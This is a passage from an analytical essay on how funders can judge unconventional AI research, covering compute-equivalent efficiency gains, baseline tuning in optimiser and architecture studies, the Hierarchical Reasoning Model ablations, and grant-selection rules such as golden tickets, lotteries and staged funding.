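|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 64 (0.64 times as much) |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 26,000 (2.6 times as much) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 10 million (10 times as much) |

Setting the two errors equal and solving gives

$$f(C)\approx 0.25\,C^{0.23}$$

where *C* is the old method's compute. So the gain has no single value, and "ten times as efficient" means little unless somebody adds how much compute it refers to.

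A laboratory limited to a compute of 100 would find the new method 4.5% worse and would probably drop it, which would be a mistake. A second run at a compute of 10 would show the new method 12% worse, revealing a trend that a single run can't show. The gap shrinks quickly as compute grows, and extending the two lines would predict that they cross at a compute somewhere in the hundreds.

This method turns small measurement errors into large errors in the estimated gain. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that language models' error falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in error can look like a 40% difference in compute. A slightly under-tuned baseline is therefore enough to make a new approach appear to save a lot of compute when it saves none.

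### Why the transformer was different

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find out which algorithms were responsible.

One study began with ablations on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million weights. The researchers swapped one part at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, tried several learning rates, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

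| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A modern optimiser (the rule for changing the weights) instead of a simple older one | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking the order of the words | 1.44 |
| A newer formula for the units' outputs | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for lowering the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

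None of these changes even doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching to the transformer in the first place, predicts a total of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that came before it, they measured only 7.9. (Reading the same runs in a different way gives 5.9.)

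An ablation, which tests a system with one part removed, can exaggerate that part's value because the other parts may have been designed to work with it. A Model T engine, for example, would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because nothing around it fits. Someone who tried this swap would give the modern engine too much credit. For the same reason, anyone who multiplies together the gains from a dozen separate papers will get a total that is too high.

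Gundlach and colleagues trained each kind of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each kind. The modern transformer's reducible error fell with an exponent of 0.093. A transformer with several parts reverted to their 2017 versions had almost the same exponent, 0.089, so the later improvements helped about as much at every size. The LSTM's error fell more slowly, with an exponent of 0.067.

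The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9 at an easy error target to 29 at a harder one, with error measured as before. According to the fitted curves, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach the harder target as the easy one.

Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. Switching to the transformer accounts for a factor of about 352, balancing model size and data better for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of 2.6. These figures are extrapolations to more than 10,000 times the compute of the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The comparison may also underrate the LSTM, because Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas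 researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers.

The 3,360 is a rough guess, but the growth from 7.9 to 29 is good evidence that the transformer differed in kind from the improvements that came after it. For a funder, a gain that grows with scale is a much more interesting sign than a large gain at one size. Such a gain is also easy to miss. The transformer was already well ahead in small tests, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that another method might start out behind, as in the invented example, and nobody would pay for the larger runs needed to show its value.

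A growing gain can also mislead if the baseline is too old. Suppose a company trains transformers of the same design every year, each with more compute than the last. Their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with the previous year's transformer. The fair baseline is the best method people would otherwise use today.

Compute-equivalent gain usually counts only training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, but those models also cost far more to run.

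### Faster training, or a slow baseline?

For years most developers of language models have used an optimiser called AdamW. Papers introducing rivals have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, yet by 2025 few developers of large models had switched. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten rivals against AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. (This is a different Wen from the one whose team trained a model to predict research results.)

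For each optimiser, the researchers changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it clearly lowered the error, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data. For the largest models, they predicted the best settings from the results for smaller models, because so many runs would have cost too much.

The old baseline was very weak. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing that one number made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, as big a speed-up as had been claimed for most rival optimisers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. With 1.2 billion weights, the best rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast, and the models they trained no longer beat AdamW's on benchmarks. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking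 of two optimisers could reverse late in training, as the learning rate fell, so anyone who stopped early to save money might have picked the worse one.

The new optimisers may not have had a fair test at the larger sizes either, so the bold claims were not necessarily hype. Qiu and colleagues argue that the best settings change as a model grows, and change differently for different optimisers. They worked out rules for adjusting the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. With these rules, three of the rivals, including a popular one called Muon, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they kept the settings the same at every size, the advantage quickly disappeared.

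Three of the four researchers behind the first study have since worked on the same problem. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each block of weights constant. With this rule, Muon trained models of up to 1.2 billion weights 20–30% faster than with ordinary weight decay. The original claims of a doubling in speed were wrong, but the speed-up of 1.1 probably understates what the new optimisers can do. A speed-up of 1.4 is useful, but it is an improvement within the current approach and not comparable to the transformer's growing lead.

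Bad tuning can exaggerate a gain or even reverse a trend. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) examined a variant of Muon that weakens the weight decay during training. When both versions used the same settings, the variant seemed to save a third of the compute, a 1.52-fold gain in efficiency. After Xin tuned each version separately, the gain fell to 1.03-fold, which removed about 90% of the advantage.

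Xin then repeated the comparison on models up to eight times as large. When both methods used the same settings, the variant's lead in error shrank by about a third. When each was tuned separately, the lead was much smaller but grew by about 40%. Someone who skipped the separate tuning would have reported a large advantage that shrinks with size, but the real advantage seems to be tiny and growing. The evidence for growth is thin, because it rests on three sizes, the largest models used only 15 million weights at a time, and the two larger sizes had just one run per setting. But all 81 training runs in the study ran on a single modest graphics chip, so a small budget doesn't justify a badly tuned baseline.

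### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million weights. Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The company credited a brain-inspired design for this result, in which a slow module plans and a fast module handles the details. Posts about HRM on X received more than four million views.

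ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then checked the result and reported its findings in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first tested HRM on 100 puzzles that had never been online, and HRM solved 32%. That is nine points lower than on the public puzzles, but a gap of this size would arise by luck about one time in ten even if both sets were equally difficult, and nobody had checked that they were. ARC Prize reasoned that a model merely fitted to the public puzzles would have dropped to around 10%. The result was therefore largely real, and impressive for such a small network. The check took nine hours and cost $148.50.

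The ablations gave much less support to the idea that the two brain-inspired modules explain HRM's score. When the researchers replaced the modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the score came within about five points of HRM's, even though they had not tuned the transformer. HRM also does more calculation than a transformer with the same number of weights, which may account for part of the remaining difference.

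Most of the performance came from an outer loop that Sapient had said little about in its paper. The loop feeds the network's answer back in so that the network can improve it. Adding one round of improvement raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled the score. The loop mattered mainly during training. A network trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher even when it had to answer in a single pass.

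HRM had trained on 560 other puzzles as well as on example grids from the test puzzles, though not on the answers. When the researchers also tried training it without the other puzzles, it still reached 31%. So most of its ability came from studying the puzzles in the test, and it could not attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. The rules allow this, but it falls some way short of the general reasoning its name suggests.

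Later work supports this. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail a puzzle with only one empty cell. HRM's repeated passes are supposed to settle on an answer and stay there, but they don't always.

A funder who had read only the headline might have paid for more brain-inspired hierarchies, because the score alone could not show whether the hierarchy or the loop deserved support. After the ablations, it would make more sense to pay for work on the loop and to ask how it compares with earlier networks that also fed their output back in.

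### Do these tests favour methods that suit today's chips?

Hooker would object that equal compute is not a neutral standard, because it favours methods that suit the available hardware, a problem she calls the hardware lottery. Neural networks were held back for decades because they need huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time, and ordinary processors were bad at this. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, researchers used the same idea to do the same job at lower cost, with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

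Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so chip makers design for methods that already have customers and have little reason to support others.

This is a serious objection to tests that measure time or money, but a weaker one to tests that count calculations, because slow software does not increase the number of calculations a method uses. The choice of measure can decide the winner. Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models, with 23 combinations of settings for each. When both optimisers trained on the same amount of data, Muon won in all 20 pairs of final tests. When both had the same amount of time, Muon still won clearly on images but lost by 3–7% on language, measured by average error over the whole run.

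The reason was that Muon's code was slow. Its updates to the weights took up 56–70% of the training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW, so it processed less than half as much data per hour. Akhtar and colleagues used a standard version of Muon on a single chip, and they cite work on a much larger model in which faster code made the slowdown far smaller. Their result on language therefore reflects that version of the software more than the idea behind Muon.

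It is best to report both the number of calculations a method needs and the time it takes. If a new method does worse on both, unsuitable hardware is a poor explanation. If it needs fewer calculations but takes longer, engineers can work out how much faster the code or the chip would have to become to make the method competitive, and judge whether that is realistic. Better software could quite plausibly double the speed, but a 1,000-fold increase would need a different kind of chip.

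However, counting calculations overrates methods that must do their calculations one after another, which was the recurrent network's problem, and methods that spend most of their time moving data. It also makes little sense for neuromorphic chips, which may not do ordinary arithmetic at all. Energy used per task would be a fairer measure for those chips.

Part of Hooker's objection still holds. In 1993 nobody could have shown what a network like AlexNet would do, because training one would have taken far too long. A failed test on present hardware is only weak evidence against an approach that needs much larger experiments than anyone can run. But hardware doesn't explain every failure. Capsule networks ran slowly on ordinary chips, which explains why few people built large ones, but not why small ones became more robust without routing, their central idea.

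### What a cheap but fair test would need

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for testing new language model designs that meets most of these requirements. Researchers train the new design at five levels of compute, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ calculations, and compare its scaling curve with that of a baseline that Wang and colleagues have already tuned at every level. Both designs use the same data. Researchers must publish their code, training records and failed attempts, and other people check whether the results support the conclusion. Designs that do well go on to a longer test in models with a billion weights.

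The procedure offers three tuning options. The simplest copies the baseline's settings and trains one model at each of the five levels of compute. This takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ calculations, or roughly 100 hours on one high-end chip running at 400 trillion calculations a second. The middle option also searches for the best model size. The most thorough tries four to six sizes at each level of compute, with perhaps 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of data per training step) for each size. It needs 64 to 96 times as much computation as the simplest option, which would take about a week on 50 such chips. A single run of the longer test adds about four weeks on one chip.

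The cheapest version is fine for a small change to an existing design, which is what Wang and colleagues recommend it for. But a really new approach would have to run with settings chosen for its rival, which is the reverse of the mistake in the optimiser papers. The more unusual an idea is, the more its test should cost, and the people with the most unusual ideas often have the least money. A funder can help by paying for the thorough version before deciding whether to fund anything larger.

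ArchSpace also leaves some gaps. It tests designs that learn to predict text, so testing a robot that learns by moving about would require other tasks and another baseline. Its main rule requires the new design to have a better curve within the range tested. The new method in the invented example would fail that rule if the range stopped at 100, so the rule should also allow for a method that is behind but catching up. The test should require an ablation of the supposedly important part and a measurement of running time. Whoever runs it should write down beforehand what would count as success, as Xin did, and should preferably not be the inventor.

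At the end of 2017, a funder choosing between capsules and diffusion models could have ordered a test along these lines. For capsules, it would have meant adding layers, removing the routing and moving from digits to photographs. Other researchers had done the first two by 2020, with discouraging results, and could have done them sooner, so the test would probably have led the funder to reject capsules. It might not have led the funder to choose diffusion. A scaling curve for the 2015 version might have shown steady improvement, or it might have shown only blurry pictures, because nobody had yet found the settings that made the method work.

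## How should a funder choose when its judges are often wrong?

A test of capsules against diffusion would have helped a funder who had already narrowed the choice to those two. Most funders start with hundreds of applications and can't test them all, so they need a rule for choosing which to fund. A good rule has to allow for the fact that reviewers can usually remove the weakest applications but are bad at ranking the rest.

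### Six ways to choose

| Rule | Who decides | Information used | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel average | A group of experts, by averaging their scores | The written proposal | An idea that most of the field doubts gets a low average, even if the field is wrong |
| Golden ticket | One reviewer, who can overrule the others | The proposal and that reviewer's own conviction | The lone supporter may be mistaken, or may be helping a friend |
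| Funding lottery | Chance, after experts remove weak proposals | Only whether the proposal passed the check | It ignores real differences in quality, and can't help an idea that fails the check |
| Programme manager | One official | Proposals, reviews and conversations with researchers | One person's blind spots affect every project |
| Long-term support of people | A committee picks researchers, who pick their own projects | The researchers' past work | Newcomers have no record, and a good record doesn't guarantee a good next idea |
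| Prize | The funder sets a goal, and a test picks the winner | Finished results | Entrants need money of their own, and the goal may be the wrong one |

Researchers can compare panel averages, golden tickets and lotteries on old data, because all three can start from the same reviews. The other rules are harder to compare this way, because a ten-year grant or a large prize would have changed who applied and what they worked on.

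### Does a lone supporter know something the panel doesn't?

By January 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields, was considering golden tickets, which let one reviewer get a proposal funded over the other reviewers' objections. According to Science|Business' *US National Science Foundation looks to shake up funding* (2023), the NSF worried about a "regression to the mean", in which panels reward the least divisive proposals instead of the most promising ones. If one reviewer in 1995 had thought neural networks were about to take off and four had thought them a dead end, a neural network proposal's average score would have been too low for funding.

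However, a score far above the others may just contain a large random error, and averaging is useful because it cancels out such errors.

In September 2026, Wang tested the idea on papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020 because that year's scoring scale had only four values. The conference had rejected 10,625 papers that had scores from at least two reviewers. To find which of these it should have accepted if it had had a few more places, Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by several rules. Three invented papers show how the rules differ.

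| Paper | Reviewers' scores | Average | Rule that puts it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | Panel average |
| B | 9, 4, 3 | 5.3 | One strong supporter; highest single score |
| C | 7, 7, 1 | 5.0 | Score variance (most disagreement) |

The "one strong supporter" rule favours papers with the biggest gap between their highest and second-highest scores. Wang adjusted this gap for the paper's average score and number of reviewers, so that the rule would reward only enthusiasm that the other reviewers didn't share.

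In the main comparison, the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted each year, or 686 in all. Wang then looked up each pick's citation percentile after two years, meaning the share of that year's submissions with fewer citations. The baseline was a lottery among all the rejected papers.

| Rule | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel average | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
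| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Score variance | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One strong supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The runners-up by average score finished 7.75 percentile points above the papers with one strong supporter (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09), which did about as well as a random draw. Wang counted two selection rules as equivalent if their results were within five points of each other, a margin chosen after seeing preliminary results. By this standard, choosing papers with one strong supporter was equivalent to a random draw when there were 686 places, but with half as many places the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

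A second check had the same result. Wang compared 698 pairs of rejected papers, matched by year, number of reviewers and average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance. Those papers finished just 0.17 points higher on average than the others.

This counts against the theory behind golden tickets more than against the tickets themselves. A reviewer with one ticket would probably spend it on the proposal they liked best, which may not be the one where they disagreed most with their colleagues. The "highest single score" rule is closer to that behaviour, and its picks finished only about one point below the proposals ranked next by average score. Wang found no clear sign that the highest score adds anything to the average, so tickets probably wouldn't improve the typical pick, though they might not make it much worse.

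The test also has serious limits. ICLR's reviewers were judging finished papers, while a funder's reviewers judge plans. ICLR's reviewers also had no tickets to use, and they gave high scores freely. About 62% of the rejected papers had at least one reviewer who scored them at or above the acceptance level. In the one set of grant votes that Wang could find, from Switzerland, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had such a supporter. A reviewer who can rescue only one proposal might think harder and use knowledge that scores don't capture.

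Wang also couldn't trace later citations for 30% of the rejected papers, mostly from the 2022 to 2024 conferences. The missing papers include 231 of the 686 lone-supporter picks. Those 231 would have to finish 18 points above the average traced rejection for the rule to beat the lottery by five points. That seems unlikely, but an advocate of golden tickets could argue that the missing papers are the odd ones that a lone supporter was right about.

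For a funder seeking new approaches, the test's biggest limit is that an average percentile can hide rare large successes. A percentile can't go above 100, however important a paper becomes. If one of the 455 traced lone-supporter picks had been as influential as the transformer paper instead of ranking last, the average would have risen by only about 0.2 points. Wang acknowledges that the test can't compare the rules on such extreme cases. The data are public, so someone could count how many of each rule's picks reached the top 1% of citations, though there may be too few to give a clear answer.

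### Who is using golden tickets?

Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme a "decisive vote" that guarantees funding for one proposal in the round. After almost ten years, Villum should have the best evidence anywhere on how such projects turn out. But the published study that Wang cites interviewed and surveyed grant holders about how they saw risk, and did not measure whether their projects did better than others.

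Villum could test this by tossing a coin for each spare place to choose between a proposal backed by a reviewer's ticket and the runner-up with the highest average score. It could then follow both groups for ten years.

The NSF has moved more slowly. Its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), published in April, proposed a unit for metascience (the study of how science works) that would try out golden tickets. A White House report then recommended them too. The NSF's technology directorate was already running a pilot, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*. On 10 September the agency's acting head, Stone, told researchers in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026) that the NSF would experiment with golden tickets for proposals "too divisive for committee consensus".

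NSF promises in *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)* to publish the office's experiments and findings, but some researchers doubt its motives. In *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, Zhang (2026) quotes Mary Feeney, who used to run the agency's programme on the science of science. Feeney thinks such an office could be useful, but only if it is independent and has no political agenda. Golden tickets make this concern more pressing, because an administration that wants to fund its favourites could more easily place one friendly reviewer on a panel than win over the whole panel.

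Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, argues that nobody can properly judge most proposed reforms of the agency because funders have run so few experiments. Golden tickets, for example, went from a pilot proposal to White House policy in under four years without anyone publishing a study of what the funded projects achieved.

Meanwhile, the NSF has made ordinary panel scores less reliable. University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process* reproduces a policy change from December 2025 that cut the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two, to save time. If two reviews of the same proposal have a correlation of ρ, the share of the variation in an average of *k* reviews that reflects something the reviewers agree on, and not random error, is

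$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.25, about what ICLR had in 2023, the share is 50% for three reviews and 40% for two. The loss is modest, but Wang's test suggests that the panel average is the best signal reviewers produce, which is a reason not to weaken it.

### Drawing lots

New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for one of its grant schemes. Reviewers first remove weak proposals, then a ballot picks the winners from the rest. Wang cites a survey in which the scheme's applicants favoured random selection by about two to one. Scientists elsewhere tend to dislike a pure lottery but accept one that follows a quality check.

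Researchers who reanalysed scores from the Swiss National Science Foundation proposed a more targeted lottery, covering only the proposals near the funding line that scores can't reliably separate. A funder with 100 proposals and money for 20 might fund the top ten outright, reject the bottom 60, and draw the other ten winners from the 30 in between.

Wang's results show why funders should not extend a lottery much beyond near-ties. Even among papers that a conference had already rejected, choosing by average score beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points. A lottery among near-ties would lose much less, because their scores carry less information.

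A lottery also stops panels from using reputation to break ties, and it gives the funder a free experiment. The winners and losers of a fair draw are alike on average, so any later difference between the two groups shows what the money achieved.

A funding lottery can correct for random mistakes near the funding line, but it can't help an idea that nearly every expert thinks is hopeless, because that idea would fail the quality check for entering the draw. In the late 1990s, many neural network proposals would probably have failed that check.

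### Trusting a programme manager

At ARPA-E, an agency that applies DARPA's methods to energy research, programme directors read the reviews but make their own choices. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied ARPA-E's decisions in 2024. As Wang summarises their work, the directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about or described as creative. The resulting projects did not do significantly worse in the short term. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, also relies on programme directors.

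These officials took the kind of risk that golden tickets are meant to encourage, with no visible harm. That is a good sign but not evidence of a benefit, because short-term performance mostly shows whether a project is running well, and it can take decades to find out whether a new energy technology matters.

Choosing contested proposals did no harm at ARPA-E, but choosing papers with a lone supporter was no better than chance at ICLR. This is probably because a programme director can find out why reviewers disagree, while a ranking rule uses only their scores, such as a 9 and two low ones. The director can ring the applicant, ask the sceptics what would change their minds, and stop the project after a year if it goes badly. Daphne Koller got DARPA's money through several technical conversations, which no scoring formula could have taken into account.

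A programme run by one director depends heavily on that person. If the director believes in the wrong hardware or theory, all the projects may rest on the same mistake. If the director leaves, the successor may not understand why the odd projects were funded. An agency can reduce both risks by giving several managers separate budgets and letting applicants rejected by one manager try another.

### Funding people for longer

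A funder can also choose people instead of projects and leave them alone for a long time. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared biomedical researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation, with scientists of similar standing who had NIH grants. The institute gives researchers years of freedom and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are shorter, cover a defined project and are hard to renew without results.

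The institute's researchers went on to publish high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the NIH group. They also published more flops, which suggests they were taking bigger risks and were not simply better at everything. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase the amount of exceptional work.

The comparison is not a randomised experiment. The institute is very good at choosing people, and its committee may have noticed differences between researchers with similar records that a statistician can't see. Its researchers also had generous funding, so some of the gain may have come from the money. Still, it makes sense that security would help. In a 2025 study, Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt found signs that the NIH penalises researchers who change direction when they apply to renew a grant. Researchers who expect that penalty have a good reason to continue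 with an unproductive topic.

Geoffrey Hinton's career is the best argument in AI for funding people rather than projects. To choose correctly among his projects, a funder would have had to back neural networks during decades when they looked hopeless and reject capsules in 2017, when they looked exciting. Paying his salary for 40 years would have funded both, and the success of neural networks would have been worth far more than the failure of capsules cost.

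The best argument against funding researchers on their record is that many breakthroughs came from people with hardly any record. *Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025), an opinion article, points out that Alex Krizhevsky was a graduate student when he led the work on AlexNet, and that a doctoral student invented GANs. Yang Song was a student too. But Krizhevsky worked in Hinton's group, so money for established researchers can reach newcomers, though only those whose supervisors like their ideas.

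In August 2026, the NSF opened 12 funding competitions worth more than $1.5 billion and encouraged researchers to ask for up to five years of support where the science justifies it. Diffusion models took about five years to go from first publication to a clear win, but deep neural networks took much longer.

### Paying only for results

A prize removes the need to recognise a promising approach. The funder names a goal and pays whoever reaches it, including people whom every panel would have rejected. Stone says that prizes suit ambitious goals that a funder can state clearly and that people could reach in many ways. Stone promises that the NSF will never dictate the method when it sets a goal. DARPA did much the same in its 1971 speech programme.

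In October 2026 the agency launched two $33 million prize competitions, one on quantum technology and one on engineering multicellular life, according to *NSF Grants*, a blog from Granted, a company that advises grant applicants. Entrants don't write a proposal or go through peer review, but they receive no money until they have done the work.

That last condition is the main problem for new approaches to AI. A company with spare chips can afford to compete for a prize, but a graduate student with a strange idea usually can't. A prize also doesn't help an approach that is 20 years from working. Paying for intermediate milestones, which Stone also plans to do, would help with the lack of money more than with the long wait.

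A prize for the highest score on a reasoning test may also go to the current approach, because the easiest way to win may be to train a bigger language model. A funder looking for something new would have to limit what entrants can use, for example by requiring the same score with a hundredth of the training data. It should also hold back some of the money until an independent team has run ablations, because a prize for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score alone would have rewarded the wrong idea. Ablations remove or change parts of a system to see which ones affect the score.

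### A few large bets or many small ones?

Whichever rule a funder uses, it still has to decide how many projects to back. Suppose each has a 2% chance of becoming a breakthrough, and one project's success doesn't depend on another's. The chance that at least one of *n* projects succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

With ten projects the chance is 18%, and with 50 it is 64%. This seems to favour many small grants, but someone with a fifth of the money may be much less likely to succeed, because breakthroughs often need a lot of work after the first idea.

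Staged funding partly avoids this problem. Suppose a funder has 100 units to spend, and fully developing an idea costs 10. It could give ten full grants straight away, or it could pay for 50 small trials at 1 unit each and spend the other 50 units on full grants for five ideas that pass. Assume that 2% of ideas are good, and that 80% of good ideas and 8% of bad ones pass the trial.

| | Ten full grants | Fifty trials, then five full grants |
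|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 100 | 50 + 50 |
| Good ideas at the start (average) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Good ideas that pass the trial | – | 0.8 |
| Bad ideas that pass the trial | – | 3.9 |
| Good ideas that get full funding | 0.2 | About 0.8 |

For the same money, the staged plan gets about four times as many good ideas to full funding. The exact figure depends on whether the funder can move money between rounds. If the funder gives at most five full grants in every round and draws lots when more than five ideas pass, the average falls to about 0.7. Three ideas then miss out in a round where eight pass, and some money is left over in a round where only two pass.

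The trial doesn't have to be very accurate. If it still passed 8% of bad ideas but only 20% of good ones, the staged plan would do as well as ten full grants. But a trial that passed 10% of good and bad ideas alike would halve the number of good ideas that get full funding, because half the money would have gone on uninformative trials.

Small trials also help researchers who can't get funding because they lack the money to collect pilot data. According to *Breaking the gatekeepers*, American medical research panels increasingly want such data before they will fund a project. The NSF is expanding its short grants, which have applications of a few pages and quick decisions, but it is making fewer grants overall. Granted counts 6,218 awards in the 2026 financial year, down from 8,647 the year before. A funder that wants more chances at a breakthrough should make more grants.

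### When the arithmetic fails

Fifty projects are much less useful if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some shared requirement, such as a much faster kind of chip, arrives in time. If it does, each project has a 10% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each project still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is 13% with ten projects and only 20% with 50. The extra 40 projects add seven percentage points, compared with 46 when the projects were independent.

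Neural network projects in the 1990s all needed faster chips and more data, so paying for more of them would not have helped much. A funder gets more from projects that could fail for different reasons, such as one that needs new hardware, one that needs a mathematical result and one that needs a new kind of data. Panels tend to reduce this variety, because reviewers who share a view of the field will give high scores to similar proposals.

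Staged funding also fails for ideas that show nothing at small scale. Suppose half of all good ideas look like bad ones in a small trial and pass only 8% of the time. On average, the staged plan would then fully fund 0.44 good ideas, still more than twice as many as ten full grants would. But it would fully fund only 0.04 good ideas of the kind that needs scale, while ten full grants would fund 0.1. A funder that relied entirely on small trials would therefore fund more good ideas overall but still miss most ideas like deep neural networks.

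A funder can keep one or two full grants for ideas that failed the trial but might work at a larger scale. Almost anyone whose idea has failed can say that it needs more compute, so the funder should ask for a scaling curve that shows the new method catching up with the old one, or at least a specific reason why small versions can't work.

### Germany's search for the next approach

SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, is running a staged competition of this kind, the Next Frontier AI Challenge. The agency will spend €125 million over 24 months on new designs, training methods and other departures from today's systems. In its call for applications, SPRIND (2026) put incremental improvements to existing designs "deliberately out of scope". The teams keep full ownership of their companies.

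A jury of researchers, investors and people who have worked at leading AI companies helps SPRIND choose the teams and judges their results after each stage. SPRIND's *1st stage of the Challenge* lists the maximum grants for the first two stages. The third-stage figures below follow from the €26.5 million that SPRIND says a team can receive in total.

| Stage | Teams | Maximum per team | Maximum total |
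|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

Applicants came from more than 30 countries. After pitch days in late June 2026, SPRIND chose ten teams, including three from Germany and two each from Britain, France and Switzerland. They started work in July. SPRIND's *Ten teams selected for Stage 1 of Next Frontier AI* (2026) names eight of the teams, including Weight Space Labs and Continuous Intelligence.

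In the first seven months, each team has to produce early technical evidence for its idea. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition to build Europe’s first frontier AI*, this can be a technical report, experimental results, or signs of a new way to improve a system by scaling it up. Accepting the last kind of evidence is a good rule because a team can qualify with a promising trend, even if it can't yet beat today's best models.

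The weak point is that only ten teams started. If each had a 2% chance of having a winning idea, there would be only an 18% chance that any of them had one, and no jury could improve on that later by choosing among them. If the jury chose well enough in June that each team had a 10% chance, the figure would be 65%. Most of the selection therefore happened when the jury had only applications and pitches to go on. The later stages, which keep six of the ten teams and then three of the six, reject a much smaller share than a trial that turns away nine ideas in ten.

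SPRIND could have used the same €30 million to give 100 teams €300,000 each. That would be enough for a fair first test of many ideas. Even the most thorough ArchSpace test, about a week on 50 chips, would cost about $25,000 if a chip rents for $3 an hour, and the rest of the grant could pay a few researchers for a year. But €300,000 would not be enough for a team that needs robots or its own hardware. The hundredth-best applicant is also probably less promising than the tenth, so the average team would be less likely to succeed.

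SPRIND wants both to find new ideas and to build European laboratories that can compete with American and Chinese ones. Tech.eu's *SPRIND launches €125M Next Frontier AI challenge to back new AI paradigms* (2026) reports that the technology should be commercially viable. To build such a laboratory, a team needs enough money to hire good people. But the two aims can conflict, because a jury that includes investors may prefer a strong company with a fairly safe idea to two students with a strange one. An approach like diffusion in 2015 would probably not have survived the first seven months.

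The NSF's X-Labs initiative funds independent organisations that each pursue one technical goal for a limited time. In September 2026 the NSF invited proposals from teams working on AI for physical systems, such as robots.

SPRIND's full list of the people who applied in 2026 with new approaches to AI, along with the jury's verdicts, would also be useful to other funders. If SPRIND keeps the rejected applications and someone checks in 2036 what became of them, funders will be able to tell how many good ideas the jury missed.

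## What can people outside the field go by?

Funders can question applicants and pay for experiments, but a newspaper reader or a small investor usually has to decide which experts to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, other people's assessments of their competence (including formal qualifications), and the number of other experts on each side. He thought track records might be the best evidence, but a new approach to AI doesn't have a track record.

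### Choosing between experts

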